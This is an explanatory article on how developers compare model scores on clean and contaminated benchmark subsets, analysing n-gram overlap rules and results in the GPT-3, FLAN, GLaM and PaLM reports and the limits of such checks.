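# Clean-versus-contaminated subset comparisons in frontier model technical reports

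## What the comparison measures and why developers make it

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of documents, called its pre-training data. Most of these documents are web pages, books and computer code, and developers measure their total length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After training, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, contains multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and the developer publishes it in a technical report next to the scores of competing models.

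A benchmark score should measure how well a model answers questions that were not in its training data. But many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in that data, sometimes with the answers. Researchers call this contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. A contaminated item is therefore a test item that was actually in the training data, in a form that could help the model answer it.

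If a test's answers appeared in a model's training data, the model may recall them instead of working them out, which inflates its score. Anthropic's system card (its published report on capabilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and adds that contamination may have inflated it.

### Why overlap survives filtering

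Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting test questions from the data before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, lists three ways benchmark items enter such a corpus: web pages quote them, other models generate synthetic training text from them, and public datasets include them. The project removed more than 88,000 documents that matched its benchmarks. Its filter compares wording, so it misses paraphrased or translated items.

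Published filtering methods can miss most training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such examples in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They then ran published filtering methods on the confirmed pairs of training examples and test items. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP, both programming benchmarks. They define duplicates broadly, counting training examples that pose a more general version of the task, and some developers would call part of this material legitimate practice. But they also found plain copying that filtering should have caught. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of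 logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the datasets for Olmo's later training stages. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Filtering is also difficult because a developer can filter only for benchmarks that already exist, and test questions keep spreading after publication. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that over three years the share of contaminated examples grew by up to 21 percentage points in benchmarks drawn from academic exams, but by 0.3 points or less in two benchmarks that people had written entirely or almost entirely from scratch.

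A developer that discovers an overlap between a benchmark and its training data after training can undo it only by training again, which is feasible for small models but too expensive for the largest. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of rules for selecting training text, removed the overlapping documents and retrained its 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch. Comparing scores on two parts of a benchmark requires no training. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) note this practical advantage in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, but say the method's main weakness is that it yields only a correlation. OpenAI made an early overlap check for GPT-2 in 2019, counting the eight-word sequences that benchmarks shared with the training text, and its 2020 GPT-3 report popularized the clean-subset comparison.

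### From training data to two scores

Developers usually match test questions to training documents using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, from "the cat sat" to "on the mat". A long n-gram that appears in both a test question and a training document suggests a common source, whereas short ones often match by chance.

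1. The developer indexes the training data, so that a program can look up any string without rereading the whole corpus. The index can also run the other way. *K2-Horizon* indexes the n-grams of the benchmark items and passes every training document over that much smaller list.

2. Each test item receives a contamination score, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the item occurs in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for web-scale text, cuts an item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and takes the share of those strings that occur at least once in the corpus.

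3. The developer sets a threshold, the contamination score above which an item counts as flagged. With a threshold of zero, any trace of overlap is enough.

4. The flagged items go into one group. The rest form the clean subset.

5. The developer computes the model's score on each group, or on the clean subset and the whole benchmark, and compares the two.

Developers can carry out step 2 in several ways. A 20-word question contains 13 different 8-grams. If a training document contains the question's first 14 words, 7 of the 13 8-grams match, which gives a score of 0.54. Counting matched words instead gives 14 out of 20, or 0.7. The *K2-Horizon* filter gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items.

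Thresholds also vary. *Infini-gram mini* calls an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* flags an item for a single shared 13-gram, much as GPT-3's developers did. In its Llama 3 report, Meta chose thresholds by looking at their effect on scores. Changing the threshold moves items between groups, which changes the result even if the model stays the same.

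### Subset gap and estimated performance gain

Reports carry out the last step in two ways. The first compares flagged items with clean items, and the subset gap is the score on the flagged items minus the score on the clean items. The second compares the whole benchmark with the clean subset. Singh and colleagues define the estimated performance gain (EPG) as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset.

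The two are easy to convert. Let p be the share of items that the rule flags, F the average score on flagged items and C the average score on clean items. The score on the whole benchmark is the weighted average pF + (1 − p)C. Subtracting the clean score gives:

EPG = pF + (1 − p)C − C = p(F − C)

EPG equals the share of items flagged multiplied by the subset gap whenever the benchmark score is a plain average over its items, as accuracy is.

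Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which the overlap rule flags 300. The model answers 240 of the flagged questions correctly, or 80%, and 490 of the 700 clean ones, or 70%, so the subset gap is 10 points. On the whole benchmark it answers 730 correctly, or 73%, so the EPG is 3 points, which is 30% of the subset gap. One developer could report that the model scores 10 points higher on flagged questions than on clean ones, and another could report the same result as a 3-point drop when the flagged questions are removed.

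EPG is more useful to someone reading a table of scores, because it estimates how much the published score would change. A large subset gap may barely affect that score. If the rule flags only two questions out of 1,000, a gap of 50 points changes the total by a tenth of a point. Singh and colleagues favor EPG partly for this reason. The subset gap is better for detecting memorization, because EPG stays near zero when few items are flagged, however thoroughly the model has memorized them.

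### Which part of the item overlaps

A test item can include a passage, a question and an answer. A contamination score alone does not show which of these parts were in the training data.

Sometimes only the passage from a test appears in the training data, as when a reading test asks new questions about an encyclopedia article. The model receives the article during the test anyway, so earlier exposure gives it some background but no answers. In other cases the training data includes the question without its answer, as when someone posts an exam paper but not the key. The model may have memorized the wording, but it still has to work out the answer. It can reproduce the answer from memory only when the training data contains the question and answer together, as in a solved exam or a copied dataset file.

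*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a widely used cleaned crawl of the web, for test inputs and answers. For tasks whose answer is a stretch of text, it found between 1.87% and 24.88% of the answers, depending on the dataset. For a separate set of language-understanding tests, it found from under 2% to over 50% of the inputs, though a high overlap for inputs is much less alarming than it looks.

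Experiments mostly support this. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, deliberately adding test material to the training data. On SQuAD, a reading test scored by word overlap with the correct answer, the average score rose from 9.1 to 9.8 with the input text alone, and to 11.5 with prompts and answers as well. But in classifying sentences as positive or negative, text alone helped more than text with labels. The models were very weak, and the ordering may be less consistent than the logic suggests.

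Many overlap rules don't distinguish between a document that contains only the question and one that also contains the answer. *Infini-gram mini* searches for the question, or for the passage in reading tests, and leaves out the answer because it may be a single number or a multiple-choice option. This is a sensible way to identify an item, but the resulting flag doesn't show whether the answer was there. *K2-Horizon* splits each item into question, answer and optional passage, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything.

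### From similar scores to little inflation

If a model does about equally well on flagged and clean items, reports commonly conclude that contamination had little effect on its score. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the standard argument for a model's robustness to contamination and doubt that it is adequate. The argument holds only if the flagging rule labels items correctly, each group has enough items, and the two groups are comparable apart from the contamination.

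The overlap rule can mislabel items in two ways. A false positive is a flagged item that is not contaminated. Singh and colleagues found many among mathematical word problems, where a phrase such as "a mosaic with chips of" is enough to produce a match. A false negative is a contaminated item left in the clean subset, such as a paraphrase or an item whose matching stretches are shorter than the chosen n. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Singh and colleagues found some overlap in 67.9% of items with 8-grams and 33.8% with 10-grams. EPG rose when the extra items were flagged, which they took as a sign that the longer n-grams had missed real contamination. This inference from scores to labels is only suggestive, because a rule that happened to pick out easy questions would produce the same rise.

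False negatives make both the subset gap and the EPG understate inflation, while false positives of ordinary difficulty shrink the subset gap but leave the EPG unchanged. Suppose that all 300 flagged questions in the invented benchmark are contaminated, and that contamination has added 3 points to the total score. A stricter rule flags only 150 of them, and the model again answers 80% of the flagged questions correctly. The other 150 are now in the clean subset and raise its score from 70% to 71.8%, so the EPG drops from 3 points to 1.2, although the inflation is still 3 points. Now suppose that a looser rule flags all 300 contaminated questions and 300 uncontaminated ones, which the model answers at the usual 70%. The subset gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the flagged share doubles, so the EPG stays at 3. The clean subset is also smaller under this rule.

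If a rule flags 980 of the 1,000 questions, the clean score rests on 20, and a single answer moves it by 5 points. The score on the flagged questions is similarly unstable when very few are flagged. Singh and colleagues note that their method cannot detect an effect when either group is too small. Developers who find no significant difference in such a case have learned very little about contamination.

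Comparability is the hardest of the three to secure because nobody assigns test questions to the two groups at random. Questions that circulate widely on the web may be older, easier or on more popular subjects than the rest. A difference in difficulty or content that exists apart from memorization is called a selection difference, and it can create a gap or hide one. For example, the 300 contaminated questions might be harder than the others, and the model might have answered 60% of them correctly without contamination. If contamination raises this to 70%, the same as the score on the clean questions, the subset gap and the EPG are both zero, but the published score is still 3 points too high.

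## GPT-3: any shared run of 13 words

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen existing benchmarks, usually placing some solved examples before each question. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. Many benchmark writers had taken their material from the same places, so some overlap was almost certain.

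### The filter that failed on books

The team tried to remove the overlap before training. Its filter searched the training data for every run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and cut out the run and a 200-character window around it. If the cuts broke a document into more than 10 pieces, the filter deleted the whole document. An earlier version deleted a document after a single match, which was too harsh on books, since a whole novel would be deleted if a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it. The filter also ignored any run that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

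A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and the team found the bug only during its later overlap analysis. Training had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine performing 10^15 operations per second for 3,640 days. Brown and colleagues judged a second run too expensive and measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead.

OpenAI had some reason to expect contamination to have a small effect. A model that memorizes its training text predicts that text much better than new text. GPT-3 did predict its training data somewhat better than a held-out sample, but the difference hardly grew with model size or training time, so OpenAI attributed most of it to the held-out sample being harder. This is fairly weak evidence about benchmarks, because the difference is an average over a huge amount of text, and a model could memorize a few thousand test questions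 without visibly changing that average.

### One match is enough

The GPT-3 rule flags an item if it shares even one n-gram with any training document, so the threshold on the contamination score is zero. The matching ignores capital letters, punctuation and spacing.

The run length, n, varies by benchmark. Brown and colleagues started with the 5th-percentile item length in words for each benchmark, so that about 95% of the items are long enough to contain a run of that length. They set a minimum of 8 for ordinary tasks, because shorter runs produced too many coincidental matches, and a maximum of 13 to keep the computation manageable. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, n is 8, and for most reading tests it is 13. For most of the word puzzles, which consist of little more than a scrambled word and its solution, n is 2.

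The GPT-3 team wanted a clean subset that was almost certainly clean, and accepted many false positives to get it. Long items are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. A 300-word passage contains 288 13-grams, and a match on any one of them flags every question about the passage. The rule also counts matches on common phrases that the filter had deliberately left in the training data. The team compared the benchmarks with its full corpus, although GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the Common Crawl documents in it. A match with a web page that the model never saw could therefore flag an item.

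For each benchmark, Brown and colleagues calculated the percentage change from the score on all items to the clean score. This is the EPG with its sign reversed, divided by the published overall score. They treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the overall score as a possible sign of memorization. They wrote that a much higher clean score might mean the rule had flagged the easier items. This looks like a slip, because the clean score is higher only when the flagged items were harder for the model.

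### The scores

In 27 of the 42 rows in the appendix's results table, the clean score is within 1% of the overall score. The rows below include the main exceptions. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP, which use F1 (word overlap with the correct answer), and the translation tests, which use BLEU (similarity to a human translation). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

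| Benchmark | n | All items | Flagged items (number) | Clean items (number) | Subset gap | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 13 | 44.3 | 44.3 (7,315) | 54.1 (38) | −9.8 | −9.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 13 | 69.8 | 69.9 (11,136) | 68.4 (737) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| DROP | 13 | 36.5 | 37.0 (8,898) | 29.5 (638) | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Winograd | 9 | 88.6 | 90.2 (164) | 86.2 (109) | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 13 | 86.4 | 86.9 (2,209) | 86.0 (2,944) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
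| PIQA | 8 | 82.3 | 89.9 (526) | 79.3 (1,312) | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| German to English | 12 | 43.0 | 47.4 (739) | 40.8 (2,260) | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| English to German | 12 | 30.9 | 32.6 (739) | 29.9 (2,260) | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Anagrams 1 | 2 | 15.0 | 49.8 (327) | 13.8 (9,673) | 36.0 | 1.2 |
| Anagrams 2 | 2 | 40.2 | 76.2 (705) | 37.4 (9,295) | 38.8 | 2.8 |
| Reversed words | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 (660) | 0.3 (9,340) | 1.2 | 0.1 |

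Brown and colleagues looked at the matching text for each unusual benchmark and offered a separate explanation for each difference.

### Reading tests: passages without questions

QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP all give the model a passage during the test and ask questions about it. The rule flagged more than 90% of the items in each. In QuAC, only 38 of 7,353 items counted as clean, so one answer can move the clean score by up to 2.6 points.

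For every match the team inspected in these three benchmarks, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers, so GPT-3 could not have memorized an answer. For DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, the team confirmed this for every matching document. The team concluded that the clean questions probably came from a slightly different distribution than the flagged ones.

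If that is right, the 7.5-point gap on DROP comes from a selection difference, perhaps with some chance added, and not from memorized answers. It is larger than most of the gaps that might be evidence of contamination. QuAC has a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Translation: one language at a time

In the German–English translation test, the rule flagged 739 of 2,999 sentence pairs. GPT-3 scored higher on these in both directions, and removing them lowered its score by 2.2 points into English and 1.0 into German. (BLEU is not an average over sentences, so multiplying the flagged share by the subset gap gives a different figure, 1.6 points into English.)

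The flagged examples matched text in one language only, mostly about events in the news, and none involved a sentence next to its translation. Brown and colleagues treated this as harmless, but it may not be, because the English sentence is the answer when a model translates into English, and having seen it might help even without the German. The larger effect from German into English would fit this, but GPT-3 scored slightly lower on flagged sentences than on clean ones when translating into English from French (40.9 against 41.4) and Romanian (40.4 against 41.6). The German result may therefore reflect easier sentences, though the team did not test this.

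### Word puzzles: easy by construction

The anagram tasks have by far the largest gaps between the flagged and clean subsets. On the first task, GPT-3 solved 49.8% of the flagged puzzles and 13.8% of the clean ones. On the second, it solved 76.2% of the flagged puzzles and 37.4% of the clean ones.

With an n of 2, a puzzle matches whenever the scrambled word and its solution appear next to each other anywhere in the training data. This rarely happens with words that are actually scrambled. The team found that the matches were typically palindromes or other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak", where scrambling had left the word unchanged and the model only has to copy it. Removing these puzzles makes the benchmark harder, so the clean score drops even though the model has memorized nothing.

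This explanation works well for the anagrams but less well for the reversed words, though Brown and colleagues discuss the two together. GPT-3 solved only 1.5% of the 660 flagged reversed words, about 10 of them. Copying the input would have solved any palindromes, so either most of the flagged words were not palindromes or the model failed to copy them. The question matters little because the 26% relative drop in the table is a fall from only 0.4% to 0.3%.

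In another puzzle, the model had to remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word. The rule flagged 8,565 of 10,000 items, but the scores were almost identical, at 66.8% and 67.1%. The matching ignores punctuation, so it stripped out the inserted symbols and produced many spurious matches.

### PIQA: memorized or merely easier

PIQA asks the model to choose the more sensible of two ways to reach a practical goal. The rule flagged 526 of 1,838 items, or 29%. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of these correctly, compared with 79.3% of the clean items, a subset gap of 10.6 points. Brown and colleagues reported a drop of 3 percentage points, from 82.3% on all items to 79.3% on the clean ones. The two figures agree, since multiplying the gap by the flagged share of items (10.6 × 0.286) gives about 3.0.

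The explanation for the 3-point drop on the clean subset mattered because PIQA was a headline result and the drop was nearly as large as GPT-3's lead. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on the official test set, and the previous best was 79.4%. The drop was measured on a different part of the benchmark, so it can't simply be subtracted from the test score.

PIQA's test set came out after the team had collected GPT-3's training data, and its answers are hidden, so GPT-3 cannot have seen the finished test. But the training data included some of the web pages that the item writers had used as sources, so memorization was possible. Brown and colleagues thought it more likely that the items copied from the web were easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. They said they could not rigorously prove this, and marked the PIQA scores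 with an asterisk.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for PIQA, with high estimated contamination and a high estimated performance gain (EPG). Either explanation would fit this result too.

### Winograd and LAMBADA: real copies

Winograd items test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", "he" is the man, but changing "weak" to "heavy" makes "he" the son. Brown and colleagues write that the analysis flagged 45% of the 273 items, or about 123, but their table lists 164, which is 60%. The table's figure fits better with their inspection of the overlapping items, which found 132 in the training data, more than the 123 supposedly flagged. If the table is right, about 80% of the flagged items were in the training data, so the rule was far more accurate here than on reading tests.

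The 132 items appeared in a different format from the test's, and the score on clean items was only 2.4 points lower than the overall score. The team still marked its Winograd results with an asterisk.

Copies of Winograd sentences in training data may help a model less than they seem to. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) studied two earlier models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same 273 items. They used a search formula to find similar sentences in each model's training data. BERT answered 79.2% correctly on the 53 items with a related training sentence and 69.5% on the other 220. But when they kept only the closest matches, the advantage disappeared and in some cases became a slight disadvantage. Of the 29 items with such close matches, 26 had exact copies in the data. They argue that an exact copy leaves the pronoun as ambiguous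 as before, while a looser match, such as "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", shows which person the adjective describes.

A rule that looks for long identical runs would catch the unhelpful copy but could miss the helpful sentence. The GPT-3 rule flagged none of the 1,267 items in Winogrande, a larger and harder successor to Winograd. Emami and colleagues found related sentences for 220 of those items in BERT's training data and 317 in RoBERTa's, and each model scored about 5 points higher on the items with related sentences. Those models were trained on different data from GPT-3, so this doesn't show that the GPT-3 analysis missed anything. Whether such sentences count as contamination is also debatable, since learning from similar examples is the purpose of training.

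LAMBADA is a more direct test of memorization. The model reads a passage from a novel and predicts its last word, so a copy of the passage also contains the answer. The rule flagged 2,209 of 5,153 items, and the team's inspection suggested that much of the contamination was real. Yet GPT-3 scored 86.9% on the flagged items and 86.0% on the clean ones. The test format may have kept this gap small, because the team presented the last word as a blank to fill in, so the model could not simply continue a memorized passage. In a version without blanks, where continuing the passage would work, GPT-3 scored 78.5% on flagged items and 77.2% on clean ones, only a slightly larger gap.

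### What the team reported and concluded

Brown and colleagues published the PIQA and Winograd scores with asterisks and mentioned the overlap next to the LAMBADA score. They dropped several benchmarks that had no reliable clean subset for comparison. Four of these tested how well a model predicts ordinary text and came from Wikipedia, which was in the training data. The training data also contained almost all of the Children's Book Test and a large part of the One Billion Word benchmark. They kept the Penn Tree Bank, another text-prediction test, which predates the modern internet.

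The GPT-3 paper found no evidence of inflated scores on the remaining benchmarks. It found no correlation between the share of items flagged and the change in score, and concluded that either its method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. If most flagged items were false positives, the comparison shows little about how real contamination affects scores. The appendix still suggests that GPT-3 is "relatively insensitive to contamination", which the results don't support because they could also be explained by false positives.

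The GPT-3 paper also states the method's main weakness. The clean subset might not come from the same distribution as the whole benchmark, and that difference could hide the effect of memorization. The paper calls this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed almost no change, and because small models, which probably memorize little, showed similar changes.

A benchmark's score can show almost no change even when the model did much better on the flagged items than on the clean ones. In 12 of the 27 rows where the clean score is within 1% of the overall score, the rule flagged less than 8% of the items, so even a large gap between the two subsets would barely change the overall score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a text, GPT-3 scored 86.2% on the 152 flagged items and 79.2% on the 9,890 clean ones, but the table shows a change of 0%.

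The other 15 rows are better evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, GPT-3 scored 75.8% on 1,955 flagged items and 76.3% on 1,315 clean ones. Memorization and difficulty are very unlikely to cancel out this closely on many benchmarks at once. But when the team inspected benchmarks with many flagged items and almost no change in score, it often found false positives or overlaps that did not give away the answer, with LAMBADA named as the notable exception. The case that GPT-3 gained little from real contamination therefore depends heavily on LAMBADA.

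### The same rule at Google

Google researchers soon adopted the method. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used it in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* for FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, and kept GPT-3's value of n for each benchmark. *GLaM* (2021), the report on another Google model, follows the same procedure and gives the number of flagged items per benchmark.

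The same rule produced very different results on the three sets of training data, flagging 60% of BoolQ for GPT-3, 23% for FLAN and 92% for GLaM. On the first round of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it left 800 of 1,000 items clean for GPT-3 but only 14 for FLAN. Wei and colleagues suggested that their newer copy of Wikipedia included the passages the test's creators had worked from. Almost all the overlaps were in those passages rather than in the statements the model had to judge, so the team thought the overlaps were unlikely to have affected the scores.

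Wei and colleagues also checked which parts of each item overlapped with the training data, which gives a better idea of how many flags mattered. In DROP, no item had matches in both its question and its answer, and in SQuADv2, 5 did. In PIQA, the rule flagged 942 of 1,838 items, but only 93 of those, about one in ten, had matches in both the goal and the solution.

Leaving aside the reading and ANLI items with almost total overlap, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a clean score more than 1% below the overall score only on PIQA and on ReCoRD, a test of filling gaps in statements about news articles. The paper marks both with asterisks and concludes that there was no evidence that overlap substantially affected its results.

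Some of the scores behind this conclusion are strange. FLAN's PIQA score is 23.7% in the overlap table but 80.9% in the main results, and guessing between the two options would give 50%. Its ReCoRD score is 4.6% in the overlap table and 67.8% in the main results. Wei and colleagues say the overlap scores differ slightly because they used a single wording of the instructions for each task, but that hardly explains a PIQA score so far below chance. Comparing 23.7% on all PIQA items with 23.3% on the clean ones therefore gives very little evidence about whether contamination inflated the 80.9%.

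The FLAN paper repeats the GPT-3 team's caveats that the rule probably produces false positives and that the clean items may come from a different distribution. DROP illustrates the second problem. Only 61 of its 9,536 questions counted as clean when checked against FLAN's training data, and FLAN scored 10.6 points higher on those than on the whole benchmark. GPT-3 had scored 7 points lower on its own clean subset of DROP.

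## PaLM: flagging items when most of the text overlaps

Google's rule for PaLM, published in 2022, requires much more overlap than GPT-3's. Jiang and colleagues describe the rule as flagging an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur at least once in the training data, whereas GPT-3's threshold was zero. Singh and colleagues also give 8-grams in their text, but their table of earlier studies lists 13 tokens for PaLM. The table is probably wrong, because Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report also gives 8-grams for PaLM.

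### From any match to most of the text

Meta's researchers criticize the single-match rule because it doesn't show how much of an item overlaps and ignores how people build benchmarks. They borrow the example of BoolQ from the PaLM study. Its passages come word for word from the web, but its questions and answers don't.

Under the 70% rule, a single quoted line no longer flags every question about a passage. A 300-word passage contains 293 8-grams, and 206 of them must match, which takes an unbroken copy of at least 213 words. But if the training data contains the whole passage, the item is still flagged, with a score far above 0.7, even when the question and answer are new. The ten PaLM benchmarks that Singh and colleagues list don't include BoolQ, but they do include SQuADv2, and the GPT-3 team had found only passages from SQuADv2 in its own training data.

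The matching 8-grams can also come from many different documents, so the rule can flag an item that no single document contains. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) kept the 70% threshold but counted only the longest single match, which avoids these false positives. They still found about 10% of their translation test examples in their training data.

The rule easily misses short items. In a 20-word question, at least 10 of the 13 8-grams must match for it to be flagged. If a web page contains the whole question with only the tenth word changed, 8 of the 13 8-grams no longer match and the score drops to 0.38, although 19 of the 20 words still match. Changing any single word from the fourth to the seventeenth is enough to keep the question in the clean subset. A 300-word passage can have ten widely spaced words changed and still be flagged, with a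 score of 0.73. Singh and colleagues note that counting 8-grams favors long unbroken runs of matching words.

### Ten benchmarks with mixed signs

The ten benchmarks are TriviaQA and WebQuestions (trivia questions), the easy and challenge parts of ARC (school science questions), Winograd and the similar WSC (pronoun puzzles), LAMBADA, SQuADv2, ReCoRD, and CB (a small test of whether one statement follows from another). Singh and colleagues report that the rule flagged between 20% and 85% of the items, depending on the benchmark. *SciLitLLM* (2024), a paper on models for reading scientific literature, gives the range as 20% to 75%.

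Singh and colleagues give approximate EPGs for two sizes of PaLM. (Their table lists the largest model as 405B, apparently a slip for 540B, or 540 billion parameters.)

| Model | Lowest EPG | Highest EPG |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | −0.6 | 4.4 |
| Largest PaLM | −5.8 | 3.5 |

A small EPG can still mean a large subset gap if the rule flagged few items. An EPG of 3.5 points means a subset gap of about 4 points if the rule flagged 85% of the items, but 17.5 points if it flagged 20%. The table gives only the range for each model, so it doesn't show which gap applies.

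*SciLitLLM* reports that the PaLM team concluded contamination had not meaningfully inflated its results. The mix of positive and negative EPG values partly supports this, because EPG should usually be positive if memorized answers were raising the scores. EPG would fall on both sides of zero if the flagged items were simply a little easier in some benchmarks and a little harder in others. Chance would add to the scatter, since some of the benchmarks, such as Winograd, are small.

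But the signs could also be mixed if contamination inflated the scores on every benchmark. Suppose selection differences alone produced EPGs between −7.3 and 2.0 points, and contamination added 1.5 points to each. The EPGs would then range from −5.8 to 3.5, as they do in the table for the largest model. The mixed signs therefore show only that inflation did not outweigh everything else on every benchmark, not that it was negligible. An average over the ten benchmarks would be more informative, but only if the selection differences roughly cancelled out.

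### Whether 70% is too strict

Singh and colleagues think the GPT-3 and PaLM contamination rules were probably too strict, which would explain why both teams found so little effect. In their tests, rules that required matches longer than 8 tokens or ignored strings that occurred only once in the training data missed items that seemed to help the model. This criticism fits GPT-3, which used runs of up to 13 words, but it fits PaLM only if the 13 tokens in their table are correct. If PaLM used 8-grams and counted single occurrences, its rule already had the settings they recommend.

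The threshold is the more likely problem. Singh and colleagues found that the thresholds giving the clearest effect on other models lay between 0.04 and 0.40. For TriviaQA, the only one of PaLM's ten benchmarks they also tested, the range was 0.13 to 0.35. Most of these values come from methods that score overlap differently from PaLM's, so they aren't directly comparable with its threshold of 0.7, but the difference is large. If items with 30% or 50% overlap did help PaLM, they were false negatives, and the EPG is too low.

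Jiang and colleagues also found the rule very strict, although they applied it to training documents instead of test items. They counted a document as contaminated if more than 70% of the 8-grams in any one sentence appeared in the benchmark. For a news-summarization test, this flagged about 590 of 1.95 million documents (0.03%), while searching for any shared 9-gram flagged 3.48%. Jiang and colleagues left the PaLM rule out of their filtering experiments because it flagged so few documents.

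This is consistent with the 20% to 85% of test items flagged for PaLM. One file can contain an entire benchmark, so a rule that flags very few documents can still flag most of the test items. The comparison shows how much partial overlap the rule leaves unflagged, but not whether that overlap would have helped a model.

### The small-model check

Testing a smaller model can help separate memorization from difficulty. Small models generally memorize less, but they should also score higher on easier questions. If a small model shows the same gap between subsets as a large one, difficulty is the more likely cause. Brown and colleagues used this argument for PIQA, where a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 had a similar drop on the clean subset.

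The check is a difference between two gaps. Leaving chance aside, each model's subset gap G is the sum of D, the gap it would have had without contamination, and M, the part that memorization adds. Subtracting the small model's gap from the large model's gives:

G(large) − G(small) = [D(large) − D(small)] + [M(large) − M(small)]

If the small model memorizes nothing, M(small) is zero. If the selection difference also affects both models equally, the two D terms cancel, leaving only M(large).

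Suppose a large model scores 85% on flagged items and 75% on clean ones, while a small model scores 68% and 60%. The gaps are 10 and 8 points, so the check attributes 2 points of the large model's gap to memorization and 8 to difficulty. But the same four scores could arise in other ways:

| Possible explanation | D (small) | M (small) | D (large) | M (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
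| The small model also memorizes | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The large model has less room to improve | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The difference between the gaps is 2 points in every row, but memorization adds 2, 5 or 6 points to the large model's gap.

EPG can also be used for this check. If both models had the same training data, the rule flags the same items for both, and the difference in EPG is the flagged share multiplied by the difference between their gaps. PaLM's highest EPG is 4.4 points, for the 8B model. The largest model's highest is 3.5, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorized more. This is only a hint, because the two maximums may come from different benchmarks.

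### Small models memorize too

Even the "small" models in these comparisons had billions of parameters, with 8 billion in the smaller PaLM and about 7 billion in the model 25 times smaller than GPT-3. Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, adding translation test examples to the data 1, 10 or 100 times, and compared them with uncontaminated versions of the same models. When the data contained both the source sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger one.

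On average, the increase was 2.5 times as large in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the small one. The check's basic idea is therefore right, but the small model's gain was far from zero. At that ratio, subtracting the small model's gap would remove 40% of the real inflation along with the effect of difficulty. The ratio comes from deliberately contaminating models with one kind of test, so it can't be used to correct PaLM's or GPT-3's results.

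Much smaller models can memorize a test if they see it often enough. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies but reached the maximum at about 100. The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems, so the models had memorized the text rather than learned to solve the problems.

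Larger models benefited more, however many copies of the benchmark the training data contained. But they also lost the advantage more readily when training continued on fresh text, so a model's gain depends on how long it trains as well as its number of parameters. Whether a model is too small to memorize a benchmark also depends on how often the benchmark appears in the data, which an overlap score does not measure.

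A small model can also look unaffected by contamination at one stage of training but show its effects at the next. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a contaminated model with 1.5 billion parameters lost its advantage on grade-school math problems as pre-training continued. Further training on how to respond to tasks could widen the gap between contaminated and clean models again. The gap reached 4% in the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters.

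### Large models run out of room

Larger models don't always gain more from contamination, so the check may not even point in the right direction. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more in only about half of their model-benchmark pairs. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, which compares more than 20 models on clean and flagged items, found that larger models generally benefited more from contamination, though the effect varied by benchmark.

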